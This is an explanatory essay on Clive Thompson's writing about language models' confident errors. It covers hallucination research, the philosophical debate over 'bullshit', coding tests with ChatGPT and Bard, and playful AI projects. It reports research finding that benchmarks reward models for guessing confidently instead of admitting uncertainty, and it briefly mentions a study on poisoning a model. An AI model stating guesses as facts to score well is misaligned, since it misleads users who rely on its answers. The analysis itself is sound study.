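# Clive Thompson on large language models and their confident errors

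## Who Clive Thompson is, and why language models state falsehoods fluently

Clive Thompson is a Canadian journalist, born in 1968, who writes about science and technology. He is a contributing writer for the New York Times Magazine and a columnist for Wired. Since March 2023 he has written repeatedly about large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets them write prose and code. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the public familiar with such programs and with their best-known fault, which is that they produce false or invented statements in the same assured prose as true ones. Researchers call these statements hallucinations. Thompson has discussed them in essays, in his email newsletter Linkfest and, in March 2026, in a magazine report on AI-assisted programming.

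### Thompson's work before ChatGPT

In the biography on his website, Thompson describes growing up in Toronto in the early 1980s, when home computers such as the Commodore 64 were arriving. His parents refused to buy one, so he read library books on BASIC, a beginner's programming language, and practised on machines at school and at friends' houses. He wrote small games, databases and what he calls "primitive chatbots". He then studied English and political science, worked odd jobs (street musician, bookkeeper, driving-school receptionist) and became a freelance magazine writer as the internet became mainstream.

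His first book, *Smarter Than You Think* (2013), is mostly hopeful about digital tools. Thompson argues that search engines, status updates and chess programs work with human minds to improve what people can remember and do. But in a passage that The Marginalian's *“Tip-of-the-Tongue Syndrome,” Transactive Memory* (2013) quotes, he says the tools make amateurs far smarter only if people understand how the tools work, which he calls "a big assumption". This condition comes from his discussion of transactive memory, the psychologist Daniel Wegner's term for how couples and colleagues divide the work of remembering. Sharing memory works well when each partner has a sense of where the other is strong, weak or biased. Search companies keep their algorithms secret, so users cannot easily form that sense, and Thompson wanted schools to teach people to read online knowledge with "skeptical eyes".

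Reviewers paid more attention to Thompson's optimism than to the condition he attached to it. In a Los Angeles Times review, *Clive Thompson's 'Smarter Than You Think' a digital love letter* (2013), Silverman called the book's stance "informed optimism" and complained that Thompson tends to draw the most uplifting lesson from each story. One of Silverman's examples is Ushahidi, a project that mapped reports of violence after Kenya's 2007 election. Thompson praised it without asking what would happen if people filed false reports. MPR News' *Clive Thompson on how our intelligence is changing* (2014) repeats Thompson's own summary of his outlook from a New Yorker interview, that people have a long record of adapting to new technology and so are not "doomed to be overwhelmed".

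His second book, *Coders* (2019), is about programmers and includes a chapter on the rise of AI. In an interview with Smithsonian magazine, *Understanding the Mind of the Coder and How It Shapes the World* (2019), he described programming as grinding frustration, because one misplaced bracket can break a program and the computer often gives no easy clue to what is wrong. He was also less optimistic about the industry than he had been in 2013. He said the people who built Facebook's Like button hoped to spread good feeling but found users obsessing over their counts.

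Neither book deals with anything quite like ChatGPT. The inscrutable tools that worry Thompson in *Smarter Than You Think* are search engines. A search engine at least leads readers to a page that somebody wrote and that they can evaluate, whereas a language model composes the answer itself.

### How a model picks its next word

Fisher (2024), a philosopher at Cardiff University, explains the mechanism in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*. Training gives every word, or piece of a word, a set of coordinates, like latitude and longitude but with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. "Dog" and "cat" might be close together on a dimension that tracks whether something makes a good pet, and far apart on one that tracks the noise it makes. The program learns these coordinates by predicting the next word in a passage of real text. A training procedure compares the prediction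 with the actual next word, then adjusts the program's numbers to make a better prediction more likely next time.

Given a prompt, the model uses the combination of words so far to work out, for instance, whether "barks" is a verb or a plural noun. It then computes how probable each possible next word is. After "The dog barks at the", words like "postman" and "cat" would be rated highly probable. The program picks one of the likely words, with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the reply is complete.

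Truth affects what a language model writes only through its training text. People have written that the capital of France is Paris far more often than they have written that it is Berlin, so the likely sentence is also the true one. This is good enough for many questions, but it fails where a sentence can take a likely form without any fact to support it.

The economist David Smerdon, of the University of Queensland, asked ChatGPT for the most cited economics paper of all time, and it named one that does not exist. Its reply listed "A Theory of Economic History", a 1969 article by Douglass North and Robert Thomas in the Journal of Economic History, with more than 30,000 citations. *Why chatbots are bound to spout bulls**t* (2023), an Irish Times column first written for the Financial Times, reports the exchange.

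Smerdon guessed at how the model built the citation word by word. Heavily cited economics papers often have "theory" and "economic" in their titles, so those words score well early on. After "A Theory of Economic", the word "History" is a natural continuation. A title about economic history makes an economic historian a likely author, and North is a heavily cited Nobel laureate. He wrote a book with Robert Thomas, so Thomas is a likely co-author. The journal also fits the subject. Each piece is a sensible continuation of the earlier ones, but the procedure never checks the finished citation against a library catalogue. Smerdon could not watch the calculation happen, so this is a reconstruction, but it explains why an economist would find the answer believable.

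The same column has a smaller example that is perhaps more worrying because most of it was right. ChatGPT wrote a story about Julie Lythcott-Haims winning a seat on Palo Alto's city council. The story was well written, but it wrongly said she was the first black woman elected there.

### Why the errors persist

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces these errors to two stages of a model's development. In its view, next-word prediction alone is not to blame, since human speakers also produce one word at a time. Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, works at Georgia Tech.

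The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns the general patterns of its training text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any model can do the sorting after a fashion: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. They then prove that a model which sorts badly must also write badly. Roughly,

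error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting,

less two corrections. One is the ratio of valid answers to wrong ones, which is tiny for something like a birthday, where 364 dates are wrong. The other measures how far the model's probabilities stray from the frequencies in its training text, and ordinary pretraining pushes that toward zero. The factor of two makes sense at the extreme. If nothing in the data separates true birthdays from false ones, sorting is a coin toss with an error rate near one half, and nearly every birthday the model writes will be wrong.

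For arbitrary facts of this kind, the result predicts a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning borrows from Alan Turing, who showed that the share of things seen only once in a sample is a good estimate of how much remains unseen. Einstein's birthday appears often enough to cause no trouble, but birthdays that appear only once, perhaps in an obituary, suggest that many others don't appear at all. In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's own birthday, telling it to answer only if it was known. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

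"Wrong" has a special meaning in this branch of theory. The framework comes from an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala and, as *Innovation* (2026) points out, has no notion of truth in the ordinary sense. It counts any statement in the chosen body of documents as a fact, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces something absent from Wikipedia, even something correct. The 2025 paper addresses this by assuming that the training text contains no errors, so a false statement is also one the training text doesn't support, and the bound covers both meanings of "wrong". Real training text contains many errors, which should make matters worse.

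None of this makes hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues note that a program would never hallucinate if it used only a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. Developers also put a pretrained model through a second stage, post-training, partly to reduce false statements, but many remain.

Kalai and colleagues answer that the tests reward guessing. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's best guess has a 20% chance of being right, guessing scores an average of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 points, while "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing would still score higher on average if the chance were only 1%. If a wrong answer instead lost 3 points, the same 20% guess would average 0.2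 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points, and admitting ignorance would be much better.

The 3-point penalty for a wrong answer can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose both answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. For the other 30, one answers "I don't know", while the other guesses and gives 6 correct answers and 24 false ones. Under the usual grading, the model that guesses wins by 76 to 70. With the penalty, it scores 76 − 72 = 4, while the other model still has 70.

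Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit at all for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit. They want the existing tests to change, because one more specialised test of hallucination would be drowned out by all the others. Each question would state a confidence threshold *t*, and a wrong answer would cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points, which makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds *t*. A threshold of 75% gives the penalty of 3 used above. (The paper's text prints 2 at this point, but its formula gives 3.)

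The argument about grading is simple. It shows which strategy earns the most points, and it is reasonable to expect that developers who train for high scores will end up with models that guess. But Kalai and colleagues did not compare a model trained under the old grading with one trained under the new, so we don't know how much of the problem the exams account for.

### Lying, bullshit and guardrails

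"Hallucination" is a contested word for language models' confident errors, and some philosophers prefer "bullshit". Thompson used that word in 2023 about code. Others have debated the philosophical question of whether it fits language models, starting from Harry Frankfurt's essay "On Bullshit", first published in 1986.

Frankfurt distinguished bullshit from lying. A liar has a view about what is true and tries to steer the listener away from it. In the passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* reproduces, Frankfurt writes that the bullshitter's intention is "neither to report the truth nor to conceal it". What he says may be true, but he hides that its truth never mattered to him. Fisher's example is a politician who tells a crowd that the people make their town wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do, because he only wants to seem sincere. Frankfurt thought bullshit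 was more corrosive than lying, since a liar at least has to keep track of the truth.

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, of the University of Glasgow, argued in 2024 that the description fits ChatGPT. They separate hard bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, from soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth. They argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth, and so produces soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it does have them, it is still designed to produce text that looks like human writing, with accuracy as a by-product. They are more tentative about hard bullshit, which depends on whether a program built to seem like an ordinary conversation partner can count as intending to deceive anyone.

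They object to "hallucination" because it implies that a model perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it. A model perceives nothing, and it produces false sentences by the same process as true ones. They also think the word leads engineers to the wrong fix. If bad perception were the problem, better sources would solve it, but by their account, attempts to connect models to databases had gone poorly.

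Fisher accepts much of this but disputes its foundations. Indifference may be an attitude that someone has to hold, not just the absence of one. Even if absence is enough, Frankfurt was describing speakers, and a thing without intentions may not be a speaker. Wind in the trees can make a "shhh" sound without telling anyone to be quiet. So she drops mental states from the definition. By her definition, a model engages in "mindless bullshitting" when it answers a factual question with a claim that it has not first assessed for truth or falsity. Plain next-word prediction fits that description, and Fisher holds that these models work this way by default.

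Fisher's main disagreement with the Glasgow philosophers is that she thinks a default can change. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell into a pond. She knew of no such incident. ChatGPT described a summer's day in 1992, a garden party, delighted photographers and a soaked but smiling Major. In November she entered the same prompt, and ChatGPT replied that no such event was on record. This is thin evidence, as Fisher more or less concedes in a footnote, because other users were still getting false stories from the same or similar prompts. She uses the example to illustrate how the default could change, then lists guardrails that could change it. Software could check a draft answer against published material before the user sees it. It could pass a calculation to Wolfram|Alpha, a program that computes answers from stored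 data. Or it could retrieve a passage from an outside source and present that instead of freely composed text.

Her standard is deliberately low. The answer need not be true, nor the source good; a person who repeats a claim from a bad newspaper in good faith is mistaken but is not bullshitting. So a model could stop bullshitting in Fisher's sense and still hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect some hallucination to continue, because when a search turns up nothing useful, the usual grading still rewards a guess.

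They also cite research that doesn't fit well with pure indifference. Signals inside a model, and its answers to questions about its own confidence, help predict whether a statement it produces is correct. A model that used those signals to withhold doubtful answers would arguably pass Fisher's test without looking anything up. It would get no credit for withholding them on nine of the ten benchmarks.

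## 2023: Thompson tests ChatGPT as a programmer

In March 2023 people on Twitter were showing off programs that ChatGPT had written for them. One person got a simple version of the video game Pong in under a minute, and another got a script for renaming files. Thompson wanted to try it too, and he described his attempt in *Why ChatGPT Won’t Replace Coders Just Yet*, an essay subtitled "The 'bullshit' problem turns up in code, too", for Better Programming, a publication on the blogging site Medium. Only the opening of the essay is free to read, and it includes the test described here. By 28 March *More reasons why ChatGPT is not going to replace coders*, a post on the blog Smart People I Know, was recommending the essay as support for the view that AI was not about to take over coders' jobs.

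The test is now out of date, because the coding ability of AI models has improved enormously since 2023. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 could succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert roughly 12 hours. By May, the research group METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

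### The to-do list

Thompson used what he calls the March 14 version of ChatGPT. OpenAI made a stronger model, GPT-4, available to paying subscribers that day, as Capelouto (2023) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that ‘surpasses ChatGPT’*. Thompson does not say whether he used GPT-4 or the older model.

Thompson asked ChatGPT for a simple web page with the words "My To-Do List" at the top and a box underneath to type in. Pressing Enter would add the new item to a list below the box, and clicking an item would make it disappear. ChatGPT wrote HTML, which sets out the page's contents, and JavaScript, which makes the page respond to typing and clicks. The page worked as he intended, even though he had mistakenly written "any list in the item" when describing what to click.

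Over the next few minutes he kept asking for changes. He wanted a "Save List" button that would store the list locally in the browser. He named some Google fonts and asked for the CSS, the code that controls a page's appearance, to use them. He also asked for different font sizes on small and large screens, a bullet point before each item, and a light gray dotted line around the input box. With each revision ChatGPT told him where to paste the new code and what it did. The job took barely 15 minutes, and he put the result online for readers to try.

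ChatGPT's first attempt at the bullet points didn't work, so Thompson had to ask again. Then, when he asked for the changing font sizes, the code no longer included the gray outline he had requested earlier.

### How a model loses an earlier request

Thompson wrote that ChatGPT "seemed to forget" the outline. The outline may no longer have been in the text the model received. A chatbot receives the conversation so far with each new message, but only up to a maximum length, so the earliest messages in a long exchange can drop out. However, a model can also fail to follow a request that is still in the text it receives.

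This is because a chatbot used in this way writes new code, one likely word after another, which the user pastes over the old code, whereas a programmer would open the existing file and change one line. An old line in the replaced code survives only if the model writes it out again. Suppose the styling for the input box included `border: 1px dotted lightgray;` and the user asks about font sizes. The model might write a new block for the box that sets the font size but has no border. That block is valid CSS and looks like a reasonable answer to a question about fonts, but pasting it in removes the outline.

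Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *FronTalk*, measured how often models lose features like this. They had 20 models build websites through 100 simulated conversations of ten requests each, and checked every feature both when the model first built it and at the end. Their measure is

forgetting rate = 1 − (checks on earlier requests that the final site passes ÷ checks those requests passed when new).

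If a model's work passed 50 checks along the way and its final site passed 40 of them, the rate would be 20%. With typed instructions, GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model than Thompson had, had a rate of 21.4%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, 4.5%, and the worst model's was 46.9%.

The models typically lost features when several requests concerned the same part of a page, such as different buttons in one section. The requests were compatible, but the models overwrote the old feature instead of adding the new one alongside it. A font size and an outline for the same input box would fit that pattern. Conversation length alone does not explain the losses, since GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled long conversations fairly well and still lost features.

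When Wu and colleagues repeated all the earlier instructions at each step, GPT-4o's forgetting rate fell from 21.4% to 6.3%. It fell to 0.4% when they also had a second program open the website, try every feature requested so far and report the faults. They stress how much better checking works than repetition, which is fair, but on these figures repetition alone removed more than two thirds of the forgetting.

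Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, found something similar in code with no visible page. They gave six models 542 small Python tasks, then asked for seven changes to each, such as checking the input for errors or accepting numbers typed as text. They reran the original tests after every change. GPT-4o passed 90.2% of them at the start and 72.4% at the end. Across the six models, between 40% and 73% of tasks lost something that had worked.

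Four of the researchers then sorted 384 failures by cause. In 55.7% of them, the new code conflicted with existing code, while only 21.1% came from losing track of earlier instructions. In the most common kind of conflict, the model was asked to reject bad input and wrote a check so strict that it also rejected good input. These models are well behind today's best, and the fixed script of changes is more rigid than a real conversation. But most of the models are newer than anything Thompson could have used, so his lost outline was not just a problem with one early version.

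### Why Thompson doubted that a layperson would do as well

Thompson wasn't sure the experiment would have gone so smoothly for someone who didn't code. He codes as a hobby, and he says this meant he knew how to phrase his requests.

Thompson's requests support his claim. He asked for CSS by name. He knew that a browser can store data locally, so a small app doesn't need a server or user accounts. He also considered people who would open the page on a phone. Someone who had never made a web page might ask for an app that remembers their tasks, and would then have to accept whatever the model produced. They would also have to work out where to paste each new piece of code, even with ChatGPT's directions.

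The programmer James Somers came to much the same view of GPT-4. In an essay that Longreads excerpted, he wrote that a layperson "can't wield it the way a programmer can".

Later evidence is mixed. In 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for programming by describing what you want and ignoring the code. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) reports that both kinds of skill are associated with better results. This fits Thompson's explanation fairly well, since a request to a chatbot is a piece of writing about a technical subject. By contrast, *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a woman with a background in educational management and no experience of software development. She got a working app in Romanian, although the tool made significant mistakes along the way. She is only one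 person, and she worked from a written specification, tested the results and had the tool correct the bugs. So by 2026 a layperson could build an app this way, at least if she described and tested it carefully.

### Errors that show and errors that stay hidden

Both of Thompson's failures were easy to spot. He could see that the page had no bullet points, or that the line around the box had gone, and a layperson would have noticed too. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* makes the general point that apps with a visible interface can be hard for a person to build but easy to judge.

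A user can see an error and still be unable to fix it. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites an earlier study in which one non-professional pasted 31 error messages in a row into the chatbot. That user at least knew the program was broken. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026), which concerns construction-site safety software, uses the term "silent failure" for code that runs without crashing but computes something other than what the user intended.

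Thompson's "Save List" button can serve to show the difference. The following is a constructed example; nothing in his account suggests that it happened to him. Suppose ChatGPT had written a button that ran this line:

`localStorage.setItem("todos", JSON.stringify(items));`

The line correctly stores the list in the browser under the name "todos". The user types in three tasks, clicks the button and sees them still on the screen. But suppose ChatGPT wrote no code to read "todos" back when the page opens. The next morning the list would be empty, though the three tasks would still be in the browser's storage, where a programmer could find them. If the user then typed one new task and clicked "Save List" again, the new list would replace the old one, and the three tasks would be lost.

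The user would discover this only by thinking to save the list, close the page and open it again. It is also debatable whether the model would have made a mistake, since Thompson describes asking for a button that would save the list, and this one does. A hobbyist would probably know that saving and loading are separate jobs and ask for both, but a layperson would assume that saving includes loading. That assumption would make the request incomplete and the fault harder to find.

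Some errors stay hidden no matter what a user tries. The MIT Press Reader's *Will AI Render Programming Obsolete?* imagines asking a model for a program that computes averages. A wrong average is still a number, so the user might not notice the error. Seeing the code probably won't help someone who can't read it. Anyone can check an average by hand with a few small numbers, but a bug might affect only unusual input.

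Security holes are even harder to notice, because a program with one can work perfectly until somebody attacks it. NYU Tandon's *It's like GPT-3 but for code* describes early research on Copilot, a tool from GitHub and OpenAI that completes code as a programmer types. A team led by Hammond Pearce found that Copilot produced vulnerable software 40% of the time. Security requirements can also disappear during a conversation, as Thompson's outline did. In one example in *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025), OpenAI's o3 included a check for overly large messages when it got the whole request at once, but left it out when the request came in stages. Thompson could see that his outline was missing, but few users would notice a missing limit on message size.

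The word in Thompson's subtitle, as Frankfurt uses it, fits these hidden errors better than the two he describes. A missing bullet point doesn't mislead anyone, but a "Save List" button that loses the list makes the user believe it was saved.

### Liberman's test of Bard

Less than three months after Thompson's essay, the linguist Mark Liberman ran a much less successful test, described in *LLMs as coders?* on Language Log. Articles arguing that language models would make programmers unnecessary had puzzled him, because in his experience the models could not do even very simple programming tasks. He tried Bard, Google's rival to ChatGPT, on the 71-word first sentence of the Declaration of Independence.

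He asked for the sentence with every other word capitalized, and Bard capitalized every word. When he asked for it backwards, Bard returned the words in a jumbled order that began with words 71, 69, 70, 67 and 68, with nearly everything in capitals. Bard counted the 71 words correctly, but when he then asked it to remove the odd-numbered words, it removed only a few and gave the remaining count as 53 instead of 63.

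Liberman broke the task into smaller steps. Bard could list the even numbers up to 25 and print the sentence one word to a line, numbered from 1 to 71. But when he asked for the same list without the even-numbered words, Bard stopped at 51 and attached the wrong word to every number except the first. It also stated that the list had 36 words, which is how many a correct list would have had, but this one had 26. The tidy column of odd numbers looks fine at a glance, and a reader has to compare it with the original to see that almost all of it is wrong.

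Thompson had a working app in 15 minutes, while Liberman couldn't get every second word of a sentence. This may be partly because Thompson asked for a program, which his browser then ran, while Liberman mostly asked Bard to do the edit itself by predicting the words of the result. A commenter called Joe made this objection under the post. He argued that plenty of people have discussed online how to write code that picks out every other word, but few have written out every other word of a text, so a model has little to imitate.

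Liberman was sceptical, and asked Bard for a Perl script to capitalize the odd-numbered words in a file. The script ran, but it put those words entirely in capitals, and the accompanying example showed something different again. He gave more specific instructions, and the second script cut each odd-numbered word down to its first letter. Both were silent failures of a sort, though Liberman could catch them by reading the output. He then asked Bard and Microsoft's Bing chat, which used GPT-4, for slightly more useful programs, such as one to extract the text between two tags. The code looked plausible, but every program failed with an error or crashed.

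The objection therefore explains only some of the difference. A to-do list is a stock exercise for beginners, so the models had probably seen many examples, and that may have helped Thompson more than asking for code did. Language Log and Thompson's essay each record one person's attempts with a handful of prompts, so neither supports a general success rate.

Google announced the approach that Joe had in mind on 7 June 2023, a day after the first comments on Liberman's post, though nothing in the announcement connects it with Liberman. In *Bard is getting better at logic and reasoning*, Krawczyk and Subramanya (2023) wrote that Bard would now write and run code in the background for tasks such as reversing the word "Lollipop". Google said the change had improved accuracy by about 30% on its own set of word and maths problems, and warned that the hidden code might be wrong.

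ChatGPT continued to have trouble with simple operations on text. In December 2024, in the comments under Language Log's *The "Letter Equity Task Force"* (2024), Liberman discussed its failures at counting letters. Readers kept offering the standard explanation, that a model receives text in chunks that don't correspond to words or letters. Liberman replied that this didn't explain why the developers kept using the method on problems where it had repeatedly failed.

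## 2023 to 2026: language models in his newsletter

Thompson launched his email newsletter, Linkfest, in early 2023, around the time of his to-do list test. It is a roundup of things he has found online. Language models come up only occasionally, usually in items about a toy, a game or an art project. These items show what he enjoys about language models, even though he doesn't trust their answers.

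Peters (2025) interviewed Thompson in *How Clive Thompson uses Buttondown to grow his linkblog's audience*, written for Buttondown, the company whose software sends his newsletter. Thompson said he follows about 450 websites through RSS, a format that delivers new posts automatically. Every two weeks he writes up a few dozen of the most remarkable things he finds about science, culture and technology, which he calls "the opposite of doomscrolling". Readers can choose to pay, but those who do get nothing extra.

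He also said that he has blogged since 2002 and needs to "think aloud, online". His remarks about AI in Linkfest are mostly this kind of thinking aloud, first reactions of a sentence or two. He picks items because they delight or surprise him, so charming uses of AI are bound to appear more often than dull ones.

### Monad-GPT

In late 2023, *Linkfest #13* opened with Monad-GPT, a chatbot that Pierre-Carl Langlais had made by fine-tuning an existing model on old texts. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen texts to change how a model writes. The model still predicts the next word, but its predictions shift toward words an old book would use. Thompson describes the texts as early English, from the medieval period up to the 17th century. He says the chatbot talks like a scholarly monk and answers using only what people knew at the time.

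In his first example, a user asks Monad-GPT for the planets of the solar system. It lists six: Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn and the Sun. It then adds that the Moon is also a planet. When the user asks why the Moon has such influence on Earth, the chatbot replies that the Moon is near enough to be almost part of the Earth, so it acts on the air and everything the air affects.

Thompson loved this, and thought he might like it even more than ordinary ChatGPT, which he had found little use for beyond occasional help with coding. He couldn't rely on ChatGPT to answer questions or write prose because it unexpectedly produced bullshit, which made it "too unreliable for any serious purpose". But he was enthusiastic about using language models for fun or art. His distinction between a toy and a reference work depends on how much the user needs the answer to be true.

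A list of planets that includes the Sun would be a serious error in an encyclopedia, but outdated answers like this are the attraction of Monad-GPT. The chatbot can also misstate what people believed in the past. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre counted seven planets, including the Sun and the Moon. Followers of Copernicus counted six, because they added the Earth and removed the Sun and the Moon. Monad-GPT said there were six, but listed the Sun in place of the Earth and then added the Moon as a seventh. Perhaps an author of the period wrote the same thing, but it seems more likely that the chatbot blended books describing the two systems. The mistake is harmless to someone playing with the chatbot, but a student using it to learn about 17th-century astronomy could easily believe it, because the prose sounds right for the period.

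Thompson's description is too generous for a related reason. Fine-tuning adjusts a model that has already learned from other text and doesn't reliably erase that learning, so modern ideas can still appear in old spelling.

He also wrote that Monad-GPT shows the value of "retrieval augmented generation", which he mistook for fine-tuning models on particular collections of text. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, without changing the model. The difference matters for his next prediction, that publishers might create a model for each new book so that people could talk to the book after reading it. A model fine-tuned on the book might imitate its style very well, but readers couldn't trace an answer to a page. Readers who want to know what the book says would need something like retrieval, which Fisher lists among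 her guardrails, because it could show them the passage.

### Poems and games without right answers

In *Linkfest #20* (2024), Thompson wrote about the Poetry Camera, which Kelin Carolyn Zhang and Ryan Mather built to print a poem instead of a photograph. Image-recognition software turns each picture into a written description, ChatGPT writes a poem from it, and the camera prints the poem on thermal receipt paper. The camera keeps no digital copy of the picture or the poem, and thermal print fades. Thompson found it witty that the owner has only one copy, which won't last.

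One of its poems is about the ceiling of an old building, where gold inlay "Deceives the eye with skies of spring". The line fits because the ceiling had a blue sky painted on it. ChatGPT had only the description, so if the software had mistaken the painted sky for a real one, the poem would probably have repeated the error. That would hardly have mattered, because the person holding the camera knows where they pointed it, and people don't read poems for that kind of information.

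Thompson's one reservation was about style. In 2016 he had met Ross Goodwin, an AI engineer whose word.camera did the same job with a model Goodwin had trained himself. Its poems were weirder, more awkward and unrhymed. Thompson found them more evocative than ChatGPT's, which he called "almost too polished". He thought ChatGPT's poems were worse because of the same fluency that helps a false statement pass for a true one.

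Infinite Craft, a game by Neal Agarwal that Thompson recommended in *Linkfest #18*, is an even better match for what language models do. The player starts with earth, water, fire and wind and combines any two. A language model generates the result, which the player can then use in further combinations. Earth and water make a plant, fire and water make steam, and steam and the plant make tea. Thompson sent the game to his family, and they spent an hour texting each other ever-stranger combinations. He produced Shakespeare, though he couldn't remember how, and began combining Shakespeare with everything.

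There is no correct answer to what steam and a plant make, so the model can't get it wrong in the way that ChatGPT got Smerdon's economics paper wrong. "Tea" is a good answer because it is plausible, and the player wants only plausibility and some surprise.

In an item on creativity in the same issue, Thompson recommends an essay by a writer named Schwartz about the Aeolian harp, a stringed box that plays when wind blows through a window. The owner chooses the notes, and the wind plays them unpredictably. Coleridge owned one and wondered whether a poet was just another such instrument. Schwartz doesn't mention ChatGPT. Thompson adds that comparison himself, as something to think about, and doesn't say whether he believes it. It runs in the opposite direction to Fisher's example of wind in the trees.

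In early 2025 Thompson tried a website, made by the artist Brian Moore, that anyone could change by telephone. He described it in *Linkfest #32*. After eight minutes on hold behind eight other callers, he asked for a large picture of a Pomeranian as the main image, and it appeared a minute later. From the look of the dog, he guessed that software was transcribing each message and passing it to a language model, which wrote the HTML and had a picture made where necessary. Accuracy matters only a little here because anyone can see whether the request worked, as with the missing outline on his to-do list, and the next caller will change the page anyway.

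### When the wrong answer is the joke

Moore also made AI World Clocks, which Thompson covered in *Linkfest #44*, one of two issues with that number. Every minute, the system prompts twelve AI models to write code for an analog clock that shows the current time and has a moving second hand. Some of the results are very odd. Thompson wondered whether OpenAI had trained the standard GPT-5 model on the works of Salvador Dalí, and called the project "a hilarious way to probe" what different models are good at.

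The joke works because everybody knows what a clock looks like, but using the clocks to test models would require someone to score them. The system requests 17,280 clocks a day, which is enough for a proper comparison, but Thompson was going by one screenshot. The funniest errors are also the easiest to catch. At 3:40, for example, the hour hand should be two thirds of the way from the 3 to the 4, at 3 × 30 + 40 × 0.5 = 110 degrees from the top. If a model drew it pointing straight at the 3, at 90 degrees, the clock would be wrong but would look fine next to a melted one.

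The issue also features a translator that turns plain English into what Thompson calls the "clotted weaselspeak" of LinkedIn. He found it "unsettlingly good" and planned to use it on *Moby Dick*. He doesn't explain how it works, but it probably uses a language model. If so, the Glasgow philosophers would accuse the program of bullshitting, and here it is imitating bullshit written by people.

Thompson's other issue 44, *Linkfest #44* (2026), has the item closest to the subject of his 2023 essay. Hallucinopedia, which he also calls Halupedia, is an encyclopedia of invented entries. An entry doesn't exist until somebody clicks a link to it, and then a language model writes it in the deadpan style of a 19th-century scholarly press. Thompson thought this was a witty way to show a real drawback of language models, which is that they answer questions with "confident-sounding nonsense".

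A Halupedia entry can be the same sort of text as an ordinary hallucination, except that Halupedia's readers know in advance that it is false. Someone who reads a paragraph copied from the site into a school essay or a forum post could easily miss this, because the copy would keep the scholarly tone but lose the context that shows it is a joke. So even Halupedia's false output is harmless only while it stays where people expect it.

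Thompson told readers to be careful when clicking through the list, because commenters on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, had pointed out that the site would also fabricate "truly awful content". Most of the entries looked merely silly to him. A toy that doesn't need to be accurate may still need some limits, because an entry can be vile even if nobody believes it.

### Serious work, and who wrote what

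In *Linkfest #25*, from later in 2024, Thompson wrote that he had experimented with the AI writing assistant in Notion, a note-taking program he uses, but hadn't yet "found it useful for serious work". The item is mainly about the small line-drawn face that makes thinking expressions while the assistant runs. He admired the drawing but generally dislikes giving AI human features, which he regards as emotional manipulation that rarely helps the user.

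By late 2025 he had apparently found at least one practical use for ChatGPT, writing descriptions of images for people who can't see them. In *Linkfest #41* (2025), the description of a photograph of the iron pillar of Delhi begins with "ChatGPT said:". The label looks like a leftover from copying and pasting, and the sourcing note at the end of the issue credits blogs and websites but doesn't mention ChatGPT. Other descriptions in the issue end with remarks like "It's pretty creepy", which sound much more like Thompson, so he may well edit what the program gives him. Accuracy matters here because a blind reader can't compare the description with the picture, though Thompson can do so in a few seconds.

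Some of his complaints about AI concern energy use and copying rather than accuracy. In *Linkfest #37* (2025) he praised a vending machine that draws pictures with a hand-written algorithm and not "some Olympic-pool-boiling LLM", mocking the energy that language models use. He also objected that AI companies copy websites in bulk and ignore robots.txt, the file in which site owners list pages they don't want bots to visit. In *Linkfest #24* he objected that companies had built image generators by copying artists' work without permission, though he liked *Secret Cars*, a book of AI-generated pictures of imaginary vehicles. The concern about energy also applies to toys such as AI World Clocks, which calls on twelve models every minute, whether or not anyone is looking.

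Each issue of Linkfest closes with a long list of links, most of them only a few words long, and several concern language models. In May 2024 Thompson linked to a paper on "botshit" and a piece on language models as ouija boards. In 2025 he linked to items about Claude, Anthropic's model, rewriting a 27-year-old program in Python (Linkfest #32) and about poisoning a language model with only 250 documents (Linkfest #41). He adds no opinion to any of these links, so they show that the topics interested him but not what he thinks of them.

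Linkfest contains little direct advice on checking AI text, but an idea Thompson described in issue 18 comes close. An artist had set up a "non-A.I." image generator, drawing pictures by hand from prompts people sent him. This reminded Thompson of a search engine he had once imagined, in which the queries would go to him. He would research each one and reply with an answer and how confident he was in it. If a question seemed unanswerable or a matter of opinion, he would send back "yeah, nope". Kalai and colleagues want language models to admit ignorance in much the same way, though Thompson doesn't present his idea as a lesson for AI companies.

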